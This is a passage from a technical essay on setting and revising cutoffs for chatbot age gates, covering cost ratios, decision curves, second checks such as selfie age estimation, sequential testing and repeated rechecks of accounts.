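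The basic conformal method can fail badly for other measures, which can go up and down as the cutoff moves. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such measures and to rules with several cutoffs, but the extension needs plenty of data. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the possible overshoot above the target shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as many labeled cases.

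Developers can also account for the cap while training the classifier. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) did this for software that outlines tumors in medical images, with a cap on the share of tumor missed. This cut the false positive rate by an average of 23–42%, depending on the cap. It is unknown whether age classifiers would improve as much.

#### Caps on both errors

No single cutoff in the running example meets the 10% caps on both errors. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) addresses this kind of problem by using two cutoffs and making no decision about users who score between them. In the example, the gate can meet both caps if it makes no decision about users with scores between about 0.6 and 1.4, who hold 19% of accounts. The caps then apply only to users who do get a decision.

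Rava and Gang's guarantee still holds if the base rate changes, as long as the score curves for minors and adults stay the same. They tested the method on predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. A conventional classifier that capped one type of error at 25% had a much higher rate of the other type, while their method typically kept both below 25%. The operator of an age gate would still have to choose a mode for users the method left undecided while it sought better evidence.

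#### Choosing between a cap and a cost ratio

A cap is better when the law sets one, the base rate is very uncertain, or the operator wants to make a promise outsiders can check. A cost ratio works better for an operator with several services whose base rates differ, because it restricts fewer adults where minors are rare.

An operator can also use both methods, starting with the cost-based cutoff and tightening it only if it violates the cap. At a ratio of 9 in the running example, lowering the cutoff from 1.0 to 0.72 to meet a 10% cap raises the total cost, by the operator's own estimate, from 285,600 to 302,600 units, or about 6%.

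### Comparing gates when the cost ratio is disputed

People who disagree about the cost ratio may still agree about which gate to use. Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to find out in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They convert both kinds of outcome into a single number, the *net benefit*, which for an age gate is

net benefit = π × sensitivity − (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) / r

Vickers and colleagues compare 1 / r to an exchange rate. A wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars has to convert the spending to dollars before subtracting it from the income. Similarly, the number of adults restricted has to be converted at the rate 1 / r before it is subtracted from the number of minors caught. In the running example, with a ratio of 9 and a cutoff of 1.0, the net benefit is 0.068. A gate that caught 68,300 minors per million accounts and restricted no adults would have the same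 net benefit.

A *decision curve* plots the net benefit of each option over a range of probability cutoffs, each of which corresponds to a cost ratio. The table gives points on three such curves, with net benefit measured in minors per million accounts. The classifier uses the best cutoff for each ratio. The device flag is the one discussed earlier, which parents set for 40% of minors. Restricting no one always has a net benefit of 0.

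| Cost ratio | Probability cutoff | Classifier | Device flag | Restrict everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 29,900 | 40,000 | −800,000 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 58,400 | 40,000 | −80,000 |
| 9 | 10% | 68,300 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 79,600 | 40,000 | 55,000 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 88,900 | 40,000 | 82,000 |

Suppose the ratios that panel members give range from 5 to 50. The classifier does best across that whole range, so the members can all support it without agreeing on a ratio. The flag is better only at ratios below about 1.8.

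The panel can't use the table to choose the ratio. Net benefit is highest at 50 only because a higher ratio gives less weight to each restricted adult. Vickers and colleagues call choosing a cutoff from a decision curve "a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding". People have to choose a reasonable range first and then see which option does best within it.

Averaging the decision curve into one number doesn't work well either, because the area under it has no meaningful interpretation, according to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025). Flores and colleagues offer a substitute based on the Brier score, the average squared error of a classifier's probabilities. The ordinary Brier score averages the loss from errors over every possible weighting of false positives against false negatives, including absurd ones. Their version averages only over the range of weightings that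 people consider plausible.

After choosing the classifier, the panel still needs to set a cutoff. Raising the ratio from 5 to 50 lowers the best score cutoff from 1.29 to 0.14 and increases the number of restricted adults from 88,000 to 399,000. An operator that picked a ratio of 9 and treated it as exact would hide most of this disagreement. Its cutoff of 1.0 would produce a loss only 7% above the minimum if the right ratio were 5 and 13% above if it were 20, but 68% above if it were 50.

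One compromise is to choose the cutoff that minimizes the largest excess loss across the range of ratios. Here that cutoff is about 0.71, which is optimal for a ratio of 16 and gives an expected loss about 27% above the minimum at either end of the range. This method doesn't establish that 16 is the right ratio, so the operator should publish the range along with the chosen cutoff.

### Separate cutoffs for different behaviors

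The classifier needs to produce only one probability per user. To treat some behaviors more strictly than others, the operator can compare that probability with a different cutoff for each behavior. The table shows this for the running example, using the invented cost ratios from the earlier comparison of three behaviors.

| Behavior | Cost ratio | Probability cutoff | Score cutoff | Missed minors | Restricted adults |
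|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic role play | 22 | 4.3% | 0.55 | 7,400 | 261,100 |
| Diet advice | 6 | 14.3% | 1.20 | 21,300 | 103,100 |
| Violent fiction | 1 | 50% | 2.10 | 53,900 | 16,100 |

These cutoffs depend on the behavior and are the same for every user. Using different cutoffs for different groups of people would raise separate fairness questions.

OpenAI takes a simpler approach in ChatGPT, switching on several teen protections together. A single cutoff for a bundle should use the combined benefits and harms of the behaviors in it. In the earlier comparison, the benefit of flagging a minor totals 35 across the three behaviors, and the harm of restricting an adult totals 4. The ratio is 8.75, which gives a cutoff of 10.3%.

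If the harms simply add up, using three cutoffs instead of that one would reduce the total harm by 15%. Using two, one for erotic role play and one for both diet advice and violent fiction, would achieve most of that, with an 11% reduction. A third cutoff may not be worth the trouble, since the operator has to test and monitor each one and handle appeals against it.

Using several cutoffs also reveals more about the classifier's estimate than using one, which tells users only which side of it they are on. With the three cutoffs in the table, someone who can get violent fiction but not diet advice, and who knows the cutoffs, could work out that their estimated probability of being a minor is between 14.3% and 50%. A parent or partner who knew the cutoffs and saw the account could work this out too.

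A minor who wants full mode could use the same information as feedback. If diet advice unlocks after a week of asking about mortgages, the minor can tell that the disguise is working and keep it up until erotic role play unlocks too. The operator can slow this down by changing access only at fixed intervals, but an adult restricted by mistake would then also wait longer.

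## Sending uncertain users to a second check

A gate with a single cutoff of 10% treats a user who has an 11% chance of being a minor the same way as one who has a 90% chance. If the operator can run a second check, it can use two cutoffs, as in Rava and Gang's method, and send users who fall between them to that check. Users below the lower cutoff still get full mode, and users above the upper cutoff get restricted mode.

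### Where the band starts and ends

C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters and worked out when such a machine should give no answer. Chow's rule, best known from a 1970 paper, is to give no answer whenever the best guess has a higher expected loss than giving none. For an age gate, giving no answer means sending the user to the second check.

Suppose for now that the check never makes a mistake and that everyone takes it. Let d be its cost to each user, as a fraction of the harm of restricting an adult. For a user with a probability p of being a minor, and a cost ratio of r, the expected costs are:

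| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Full mode | p × r |
| Restricted mode | 1 − p |
| Second check | d |

The check costs least when

d / r < p < 1 − d

With a ratio of 9 and a check that is a fifth as harmful as a restriction, the band runs from a 2.2% to an 80% probability that the user is a minor. In the running example, that covers scores from about 0.21 to 2.79. The gate would miss only 3,600 minors and restrict 2,400 adults. Total harm, including the burden of the checks, would fall from 285,600 units to about 125,000. But the operator would have to check 449,000 accounts, or 45% of the service, and 83% of them would belong to adults.

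The band narrows as the burden of the check increases. At a burden of 0.5, it runs from 5.6% to 50%. At 0.9, the two edges meet at 10%, the original single cutoff, and the check isn't worth using on anyone.

### When users skip the check

A second check can be wrong. In 1980 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, give it, or first order an imperfect test that carries some risk. Below the *testing threshold*, the disease is too unlikely to justify the test. Above the *test-treatment threshold*, it is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing. An operator running an age gate has the same three choices, but less control than a doctor over who takes the test.

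Suppose the operator in the running example restricts everyone who scores above 1.0 and lets them take a second check to lift the restriction. If 60% of the flagged adults take it and 95% of those pass, 61,400 of the 142,800 flagged adults stay restricted. If 30% of the flagged minors take it and 5% of those pass, the number of missed minors rises from 15,900 to about 17,100.

Of the 61,400 adults who stay restricted, 57,100 never tried the check, so an operator that advertises only its 95% pass rate leaves out most of them. These adults may not have noticed the restriction, or may not want to send their passport to a stranger. Raising the pass rate from 95% to 99% would free another 3,400 adults, while persuading 70% of adults to try instead of 60% would free another 13,600.

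A way out makes it less costly to flag an adult, so the operator can afford to flag more people. Say an attempt costs an adult 0.2 of a restriction in time and lost privacy. The average flagged adult then bears 0.43 units of harm from staying restricted and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 from attempts, or 0.55 in total. Flagging a minor still has 98.5% of its benefit, because only 1.5% of flagged minors get through. At a ratio of 9, the operator should flag a user when

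p × 9 × 0.985 > (1 − p) × 0.55

This holds when p is above about 5.8%, compared with 10% without the check. The score cutoff falls from 1.0 to 0.71. At that cutoff, the gate flags 215,400 adults. After the check, 92,600 of them stay restricted and 11,200 minors are missed. Most of the gain comes from adding the check, which reduces the total harm from 285,600 units to 232,700 even if the cutoff doesn't move. Moving the cutoff reduces it further, to 219,100.

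The upper edge of the band depends on how many minors get past the check. Offering the check produces an average benefit of 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.2) = 0.45 units per flagged adult and an average harm of 9 × 0.015 = 0.135 units per flagged minor. The benefit outweighs the harm when p is below about 77%.

The 77% cutoff matters little in practice. Refusing the check to everyone above it would keep about 360 minors out of full mode but leave 3,100 adults with no appeal, and the net effect would be to reduce total harm by less than 1%. New York's rules and the Meta settlement also require an appeal. An operator could let everyone take the check but ask the users most likely to be minors for a document instead of a selfie.

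Other checks give quite different bands. The rates below are invented, and the ratio is still 9. The pass rate is a share of the adults who try the check, while the next-to-last column is a share of all flagged minors.

| Check | Adults who try | Adults who pass | Cost of an attempt | Minors who get through | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 60% | 95% | 0.2 | 1.5% | 5.8%–77% |
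| Easier and more accurate | 90% | 98% | 0.05 | 1.5% | 1.8%–86% |
| Widely avoided | 10% | 95% | 0.2 | 1.5% | 9.4%–36% |
| Easily fooled | 60% | 95% | 0.2 | 30% | 8.0%–14% |

An easy, accurate check justifies a stricter gate that flags many more people, but a check that users avoid does not. If the operator offered the widely avoided check to everyone above a score of 1.0, 13,600 adults would gain access, but the harm from the 1,300 minors who also got through, plus the burden of the attempts, would slightly outweigh that benefit.

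The easily fooled check is much worse because it would release 25,200 minors from restricted mode. It is worth offering only to users who are probably adults but whose estimated probability of being an adult is slightly too low to give them unrestricted access without a check.

### NIST's Challenge-T design

Sellers of age-restricted goods have long used a simple version of this approach. Many British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification before selling them alcohol, although the legal age is 18. Under the general rule, which NIST calls "Challenge-T", anyone whose photograph gets an age estimate below the challenge age T goes on to a stronger check. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes 25 as the standard challenge age for a legal limit of 18, and lists document scans, credit cards, mobile-operator lookups and digital identity wallets as possible stronger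 checks.

Challenge-T has only one cutoff, so a person who looks 10 gets the same further check as one who looks 24, and nobody is refused based on a photograph alone.

Hanaoka and colleagues summarize the two errors as *ineffectiveness*, the share of underage people who get through unchallenged, and *inconvenience*, the share of people of legal age who face a further check. Both are weighted averages over single years of age:

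Σ wᵢ uᵢ eᵢ / Σ wᵢ uᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of the population aged i, uᵢ is the likelihood that someone of that age would try to use the service, and eᵢ is the error rate at that age. Ineffectiveness sums over the ages below the legal limit, and inconvenience sums over the rest. Hanaoka and colleagues considered giving less weight to the inconvenience to adults younger than T, who could expect a challenge. They decided against it because the challenge exists only to make up for imperfect technology.

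The table gives both measures for two algorithms from the August 2025 update of the NIST report, with a legal limit of 18.

| Challenge age | Regula: minors passed | Regula: adults checked | ROC: minors passed | ROC: adults checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 0.1% | 21.6% |

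ROC's algorithm seems to challenge fewer adults, which isn't necessarily a sign of accuracy. When T is 25, software that estimated every age correctly would still challenge everyone from 18 to 24. That is 7 of the 54 equally weighted ages in NIST's adult average, or 13.0%. An algorithm can get well below 13.0% only by overestimating the ages of young adults, which would probably mean overestimating the ages of some 17-year-olds too.

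#### A problem with the weights

The figures for minors need more caution because the published averages seem to reverse the weights in the report's example. In that example, 60% of 17-year-olds would try to get past the check, but only about 1% of 13-year-olds would. Yet giving 14-year-olds 64% of the weight and 17-year-olds 3% reproduces the Challenge-25 figures for all six algorithms in the 2024 report. That report's formula for uᵢ has the same reversal.

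Reversing the weights to match the example raises the share of minors who pass at a challenge age of 25 from 0.3% to about 1.9% for Regula and from 1.2% to about 5.3% for ROC. For Yoti's 2024 algorithm, the share rises from the 2.9% given earlier to about 9%, and for Incode it rises from 1.2% to about 3.9%. These higher figures are more realistic for a service that older teenagers are the most eager to use.

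#### Progress since 2024

Rates for a single year of age avoid this problem. In May 2024, with good-quality photographs from immigration offices, the share of 17-year-olds who passed a Challenge-25 check ranged from 4.7% for Incode's algorithm to 35.3% for Neurotechnology's. By August 2025, Hanaoka and colleagues had results for 33 algorithms, and the shares ranged more widely, from 1.9% to 52.2%. A vendor's presence in the NIST test is therefore not evidence that its software works well.

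The best rate in May 2026 was 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 percentage point, for an algorithm from the German company Dermalog, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. This figure is probably also for 17-year-olds, since Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance* describes the benchmark as one for people close to 17. The gain since August 2025 is well within the margin of error. NIST updated its results again on July 29, 2026. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reports that the rankings still change with the age weighting, image resolution and threshold.

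Results are worse on lower-quality photographs. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST* reports that the best algorithm in May 2024 had an error rate of 13.0% on webcam images from border crossings. A selfie taken in a dim bedroom may be closer to those images than to an office portrait. NIST doesn't test disguises, cosmetics or attempts to fool the camera.

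All these figures are for age estimates made from faces. They can help an operator choose a selfie check, but they provide no evidence about a classifier that guesses age from conversations. An operator can use the same design by giving full mode only to users whose conversations look clearly adult, but it has to measure the error rates itself.

A selfie can also be a poor second check for young adults, whom a chat classifier is most likely to flag by mistake. If 60% of the flagged adults who try the check are between 18 and 24, a challenge age of 25 would let only the other 40% pass, even if the software estimated every age correctly. In the running example, that would leave 108,500 adults restricted instead of 61,400, unless the operator also accepted documents.

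### How the errors of two tests combine

Suppose every user takes a second test that misses 5% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. The operator could restrict only users flagged by both tests, or any user flagged by either one.

If both tests must agree to restrict a user, an adult is restricted only when both are wrong, which happens to 15.9% × 5% = 0.8% of adults. If either test is enough to restrict a user, multiplying the two tests' miss rates gives the share of minors whom the gate misses. The last column uses a ratio of 9 and counts 0.2 units for each adult who takes the second test.

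| Rule for restricting a user | Missed minors | Restricted adults | Accounts that need the second test | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 15,900 | 142,800 | 0 | 285,600 |
| Both tests flag | 20,100 | 7,100 | 226,900 | 216,300 |
| Either test flags | 800 | 180,700 | 773,100 | 339,200 |
| Second test flags | 5,000 | 45,000 | 1,000,000 | 270,000 |

Requiring both tests to agree does the least harm here, largely because only flagged users need the second test. An appeal works the same way, except that many people don't use it. If the tests were no trouble to take, using the second test alone would do the least harm, at 90,000 units, so the classifier is useful mainly because it spares most people that test.

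#### Why correlated errors spoil the multiplication

Multiplying the error rates works only if, among adults and among minors separately, an error on one test doesn't make an error on the other more likely. This is often untrue. If the second test wrongly flagged 20% of the adults the classifier flagged, rather than 5%, the rule that requires both tests to agree would leave 28,600 adults restricted instead of 7,100. The second test could still have an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, so the problem wouldn't be visible in a vendor's accuracy report.

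Age alone can produce a correlation like this if both tests miss older minors more often than younger ones. At a challenge age of 25, ROC's 2024 algorithm let through 2.0% of 14-year-olds and 10.3% of 17-year-olds, according to Hanaoka and colleagues. Suppose a chat classifier misses 5% of 14-year-olds and 27% of 17-year-olds, and a service has equal numbers of each. Multiplying the average miss rates, 6.15% and 16%, gives an estimate that both tests will miss 0.98% of minors. Multiplying the rates within each age and then averaging gives 1.44%, which is nearly 50% higher.

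Buying a second face-estimation product may not solve this either. NIST ran six companies' algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. All six tended to overestimate his age, typically by around five years, and rarely underestimated it. Several products could also mistake the same older-looking teenager for an adult.

Some errors vary from one photograph to the next. In a 60-second video of one of the NIST researchers, the age estimates changed considerably even while he was almost still, and more when he talked, smiled or frowned. This is a problem if users can keep trying. A minor with an independent 5% chance of passing each time would have a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If the same 5% of minors always passed and the rest always failed, the share who passed would stay at 5%. The real figure is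 probably between these, so an operator should limit retries or combine the estimates from several photographs.

A second check is most useful when it relies on a different kind of evidence from the first. A 19-year-old who looks 16 or asks about homework can be mistaken for a minor, but neither trait makes their identity document less reliable. A minor can still borrow an older sibling's document. The best way to measure how much the two checks' errors overlap is to give both checks to the same people of known age and count how often both are wrong.

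### Appeals, compulsory checks and checks on request

The operator also has to decide when to ask for the check. An *optional appeal*, which ChatGPT offers, puts flagged users in restricted mode and lets them prove their age. A *compulsory check* locks flagged users out of the service until they take it. A *check on request* happens only when flagged users ask for a restricted behavior, much as a shop asks for identification only when someone tries to buy alcohol.

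To compare the three, suppose that 85% of flagged adults and 50% of flagged minors take a compulsory check and the rest leave the service. For the check on request, suppose that 20% of flagged adults and 30% of flagged minors ask for a restricted behavior, and that 75% of those adults and 50% of those minors then take the check. These rates are invented. Pass rates are still 95% for adults and 5% for minors.

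| Design | Checks carried out | Adults left without access | Extra minors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional appeal | 110,900 | 61,400 in restricted mode | 1,300 |
| Compulsory check | 163,400 | 21,400 leave, 6,100 in restricted mode | 2,100 |
| Check on request | 34,000 | 8,200 refused a behavior they asked for | 600 |

The compulsory check gives full mode to more adults than the appeal does, but it collects the most personal data and drives away 21,400 adults and 42,100 minors, who lose even restricted mode. A compulsory check makes more sense when the whole service is unsuitable for minors, as with a companion app built around erotic role play, because there is no restricted mode worth keeping.

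The check on request does best in the table, partly because most flagged adults never ask for anything that the gate would block. But it can protect minors only from things they ask for. A teenager doesn't request emotional dependence or excessive flattery, so protections against them have to be on from the start. So do reminders to take a break, which a teenager may never ask for. Self-harm is also a difficult case, because asking a user in crisis for identification is a bad response. The model should give a safe, supportive answer first, whatever the user's age.

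Asking for proof of age at the moment of the request can also put adults off. Someone who would show a passport to correct a mistake about their age may not want to show it to unlock erotica, even if the operator promises to keep the record of the passport check separate from the record of the request.

A mixed design avoids some of these problems. The operator can immediately turn on the less intrusive protections for flagged users, allow an appeal at any time, and ask for a check when a user requests one of the riskier behaviors.

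For the riskiest behaviors, the operator could ask everyone who requests them to take the second check, including users the classifier did not flag. If 30% of the 15,900 missed minors and 20% of the 757,200 unflagged adults asked for erotic role play, the check would reach 4,800 minors and 151,400 adults. If they took and passed the check at the same rates, extending it to them would be worthwhile at a cost ratio of 22, the ratio used earlier for erotic role play, but not at 9.

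## Revising the decision as evidence accumulates

A second check improves the evidence by asking users for something. A chatbot can also improve it by waiting, because the same user returns many times and each session adds a little evidence. Suppose each session produces a score that averages 0 for adults and 0.5 for minors, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. One score is very weak evidence, but if sessions are independent, 16 of them separate the groups as well as the running example's classifier does.

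### Wald's sequential test

The standard method for deciding when to stop waiting is the *sequential probability ratio test*. The statistician Abraham Wald designed it in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019), and published it as Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The operator first chooses α, the chance of restricting an adult, and β, the chance of missing a minor. After each session it does the following:

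1. Work out how many times as likely the session's score is for a minor as for an adult, and take the natural logarithm.
2. Add the result to the account's running total, which starts at 0.
3. Restrict the user if the total has reached ln((1 − β)/α), and give them full mode if it has fallen to ln(β/(1 − α)). Otherwise, wait for the next session.

In this example, a session with score x adds 0.5x − 0.125 to the total. A score of 1.2 adds 0.475, a score of −0.3 subtracts 0.275, and a score of 0.25, halfway between the two averages, leaves the total unchanged.

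With α at 1% and β at 5%, the bounds are 4.55 and −2.99. A minor's total rises by 0.125 per session on average, and an adult's falls by the same amount. Dividing the average total at the end of the test by the average change per session gives the expected length:

minors: (0.95 × 4.55 − 0.05 × 2.99) / 0.125 ≈ 33 sessions

adults: (0.99 × 2.99 − 0.01 × 4.55) / 0.125 ≈ 23 sessions

A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need ((2.33 + 1.64) / 0.5)², or about 63 sessions, for everyone. The sequential test shortens the average test by a larger fraction when the operator wants fewer errors. In the setting of *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026), where evidence arrives continuously and the two error rates are equal, the sequential test needs on average 49% of the fixed length for 5% errors and 42% for 1% errors.

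These are averages, and some users take much longer. About 11% of minors and 5% of adults in the example would still be unclassified after 63 sessions. The operator therefore needs a maximum wait, after which it can apply the cutoff it calculated from its cost ratio.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test can use fewer sessions on average without making more errors of at least one kind. This holds for both minors and adults, so the operator doesn't have to lengthen the wait for one group to shorten it for the other. The result assumes that the operator knows the exact distribution of scores in each group, and that a user's sessions are independent draws from one of those two distributions.

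The two formulas for the bounds are approximations, because the last session usually carries the total past a bound (overshoot) rather than exactly onto it. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that the real error rates can differ from the chosen ones as a result. Any excess is small here, since the test restricts at most α/(1 − β) = 1.05% of adults and misses at most β/(1 − α) = 5.05% of minors, and the two rates add up to no more than 6%. The formula for the average length also ignores overshoot, and *Wald-Kernel* (2015) notes that this formula requires each observation to be small compared with the bounds. In the example, overshoot adds two or three sessions to the average.

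Differences between users are a much bigger problem. Wald's test treats all adults alike, but a teacher who discusses homework every day might have sessions that average 0.5, just like a typical minor's, so the test would restrict the teacher about 95% of the time. An adult whose sessions average 0.25 would have about a 40% chance of restriction. More sessions wouldn't help either of them, because the evidence is consistently misleading. An operator that sets α at 1% could easily restrict far more than 1% of its adults, and it can find out only by running the test on adults of known age.

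Adding the logarithms can also count the same evidence twice. OpenAI lists account age among ChatGPT's signals. A two-year-old account is slightly more likely to belong to an adult, but that should enter the total once, not after every session. If the classifier recalculates a monthly score from the user's whole history, adding each new score to the total would also count earlier evidence again.

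### The mode while waiting

Users spend the waiting period in one mode or the other, so postponing the decision doesn't postpone the harm. In the running example, with 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults, the cost of each starting mode is:

| Starting mode | Who is in the wrong mode | Average wait | Total sessions in the wrong mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Minors | 33 sessions | 3.3 million |
| Restricted | Adults | 23 sessions | 21 million |

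If everyone starts in restricted mode, adults lose about 6.3 full-mode sessions for each one denied to a minor. An operator that considers one full-mode session for a minor as bad as nine restricted sessions for adults should start users in restricted mode, while one that considers it only as bad as five should start them in full mode. The wait also depends on how often people use the service. Twenty-three sessions take about three weeks for an adult who chats every day and more than five months for one who chats once a week.

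There are two other reasons to start new accounts in restricted mode. An adult can leave restricted mode early by taking a second check, while a minor in full mode has little reason to take one. If new accounts start in full mode, a minor whom the gate has restricted can also open another account and get another 33 sessions of full mode on average. The operator could try to link accounts through phone numbers or devices, but that means collecting more data about everyone.

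The starting probability should be the share of minors among new accounts, which may differ from the share among all accounts. If many teenagers join every September, minors could make up 20% of that month's new accounts even if they are 10% of all accounts.

Discord uses different starting modes in different places. In September 2026 it began estimating users' age groups from signals such as account age and the kinds of servers they belong to, and it expected more than 90% of users never to have to confirm their age. When the model doesn't yet have enough signals about an account, Discord doesn't assign it to an age group and applies extra protections until it does, though the user can still message friends and join voice calls. In the United Kingdom, Discord doesn't use the model to assign age groups, and the protections stay on until users confirm that they are adults. The British arrangement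 misses fewer minors, but every adult who wants age-restricted content has to prove their age.

A chatbot could likewise unlock some behaviors immediately and others later. The table applies the invented cost ratios for three behaviors to a new account with a 10% chance of belonging to a minor. The last column shows the running total at which the user's probability would cross each behavior's cutoff.

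| Behavior | Cost ratio | Probability cutoff | On a new account | Changes when the total reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic role play | 22 | 4.3% | Closed | −0.89 (opens) |
| Diet advice | 6 | 14.3% | Open | 0.41 (closes) |
| Violent fiction | 1 | 50% | Open | 2.20 (closes) |

The average adult would get erotic role play after seven to ten sessions, instead of waiting for the whole test to finish. But up to 41% of minors would also reach −0.89 at some point, because a few adult-looking sessions are enough. If harm builds up a little with each session in the wrong mode, brief mistakes do little harm and the cutoffs in the table are about right. If a single exposure causes most of the harm, the operator should wait for the total to reach −2.99, which at most 5% of minors ever would. An average adult would then wait about 24 sessions, or take the second check.

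### Rechecking against the same cutoff

An operator that doesn't keep a running total may simply rerun its classifier every month and flag anyone above the usual cutoff. Each run gives adults another chance of a false alarm. If the monthly false-alarm rate is 1% and the errors are independent, the share of adults flagged at least once in a year is

1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%

In the running example, that is about 102,000 adults, although the operator's monthly report would show only 9,000. If a flag lasts until the user appeals, the restricted adults accumulate. If each month's result replaces the last, only about 9,000 are restricted at any one time, but all 102,000 are still restricted at some point in the year. At the other extreme, if the classifier flagged the same adults every month, the yearly figure would stay at 1%, and those adults would stay restricted unless they appealed.

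Roblox's *Beyond the Selfie* (2026) reports that the game platform scores accounts every day, and that more than 99% of its high-confidence estimates stay in the same broad age band from one day to the next. Even small daily changes can add up. If a random 1% of accounts changed band each day, 26% would change at least once within 30 days. The share would be much lower if the same unsettled accounts kept switching back and forth. The share of accounts that change band in a year would be more useful than the daily figure.

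A stricter monthly cutoff is one remedy, but an inefficient one. To keep the yearly false-alarm rate at 1%, the monthly rate would have to be about 0.08%. The classifier in the running example would then catch 13% of minors each month, compared with 37% at a monthly rate of 1%.

Keeping a single running total per account makes better use of the evidence, because an ordinary February can offset a suspicious January. It also lets the operator limit the share of adults it ever restricts, however often it checks. Raising e to the power of the running total gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the user's whole record is for a minor as for an adult. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an adult's likelihood ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the operator restricts users only at a ratio of 100, or a total of 4.61, it will never restrict more than 1% of adults. The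 bound from Wald's formula was 4.55, so the guarantee requires less than one extra session on average.

Statisticians call a test with this property *anytime-valid*. Fischer and Ramdas describe a more general form that doesn't need a likelihood ratio. The operator multiplies nonnegative numbers called sequential *e-values*, each of which has an expected value of at most 1 for an adult, given everything that came before. Ville's inequality applies to their product.

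An operator could build such a test using only monthly flags. The operator gives each account a starting score of 1, then multiplies it by 10.9 in a month when the classifier flags the account and by 0.9 in a month when it doesn't. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an adult's expected multiplier is 0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1, as required. The operator restricts the account when the score reaches 100, which takes two flags in the first three months or three flags in the first 27. No more than 1% of adults would ever be restricted, while minors whom the classifier flags in 37% of months would be caught after about seven months on average. Acting on the first flag would catch them in under three months, so protecting adults this way leaves those minors unrestricted more than twice as long.

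This guarantee holds only if the operator is right about how adults behave. If an adult flagged in January has a 30% chance of another flag in February, the expected multiplier for February is 3.9 instead of 1, and the guarantee fails. A wrong guess about how minors behave makes the test slower at catching them but doesn't restrict more adults.

### When users can repeat the check

Repetition also helps minors pass as older when they choose how often to try. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, asked AI models whether children in short recordings were over 13. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered yes 6.1% of the time when the recordings had background noise. Over 27 queries per child, 67.9% of the children passed as over 13 at least once.

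If the errors had been independent, about 82% of the children would have passed. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that the errors were partly correlated, though with only 28 children, chance could explain some of the gap. The pattern was clearer for another model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which was wrong 17.4% of the time. If its errors had been independent, more than 99% of the children would have passed, but 82.1% did.

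Limiting attempts helps, but the rule for combining them matters more. If each attempt independently has a 6.1% chance of wrongly passing a child, a child who gets three attempts and needs only one success passes 17% of the time. Requiring two successes out of three lowers this to 1.1%. The rule also helps adults, since those who pass a single attempt 95% of the time will succeed in at least two of three 99% of the time. The operator should therefore keep and count failed attempts instead of starting afresh each time.

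Voting corrects only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. When Stewart and colleagues counted a child as misclassified only if a majority of the 27 answers were wrong, the share of children Gemini misclassified fell from 67.9% to zero. In a different set of six-second recordings, however, the three models they tested got between 12% and 38% of the children wrong most of the time, and more retries would not have corrected those errors.

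They also tried accepting a child as over 13 only if the model answered yes and, when asked separately, estimated an age of at least 13. This brought the error per attempt below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and recording type. In the worst case, 23.6% of children still passed at least once in three attempts. A better check makes retrying less effective, but an operator still needs to limit retries on new accounts as well as old ones.

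### Separate cutoffs for entering and leaving

With a single cutoff, users near it can switch modes repeatedly without any real change in the evidence. In the running example, an adult whose monthly score varies around the cutoff of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3 has an even chance of changing modes each month, or about six changes a year.

The operator can prevent most of these changes by requiring stronger evidence to change a user's mode than to keep it. Suppose users enter restricted mode only when their score rises above 1.4, where they have about a 20% chance of being minors, and leave it only when the score falls below 0.6, where the chance is about 5%. The same adult would then change modes about once a year.

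The 19% of accounts between the two cutoffs keep whatever mode they already have, so the starting mode has a large effect:

| Users between the cutoffs | Missed minors | Restricted adults |
|---|---|---|
| Started in full mode | 27,400 | 72,700 |
| Started in restricted mode | 8,100 | 246,800 |

Two users with identical scores can therefore get different modes because one of them looked younger six months ago. This is hard to justify to the restricted user, though less annoying than losing and regaining access every few weeks. A wider gap reduces switching but leaves more people in the wrong mode, so the operator should make it only as wide as the disruption from switching justifies.

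Switching modes by mistake can do more harm in one direction than the other. When ChatGPT moves an account out of teen mode, OpenAI unlinks it from the parent's account, so the parent stops getting safety alerts and can no longer manage the teenager's settings. If the user later proves to be under 18, the parent may have to link the accounts again. A teenager wrongly placed in full mode for a week could therefore have fewer protections for much longer. This is a good reason to require strong evidence before anyone leaves restricted mode.

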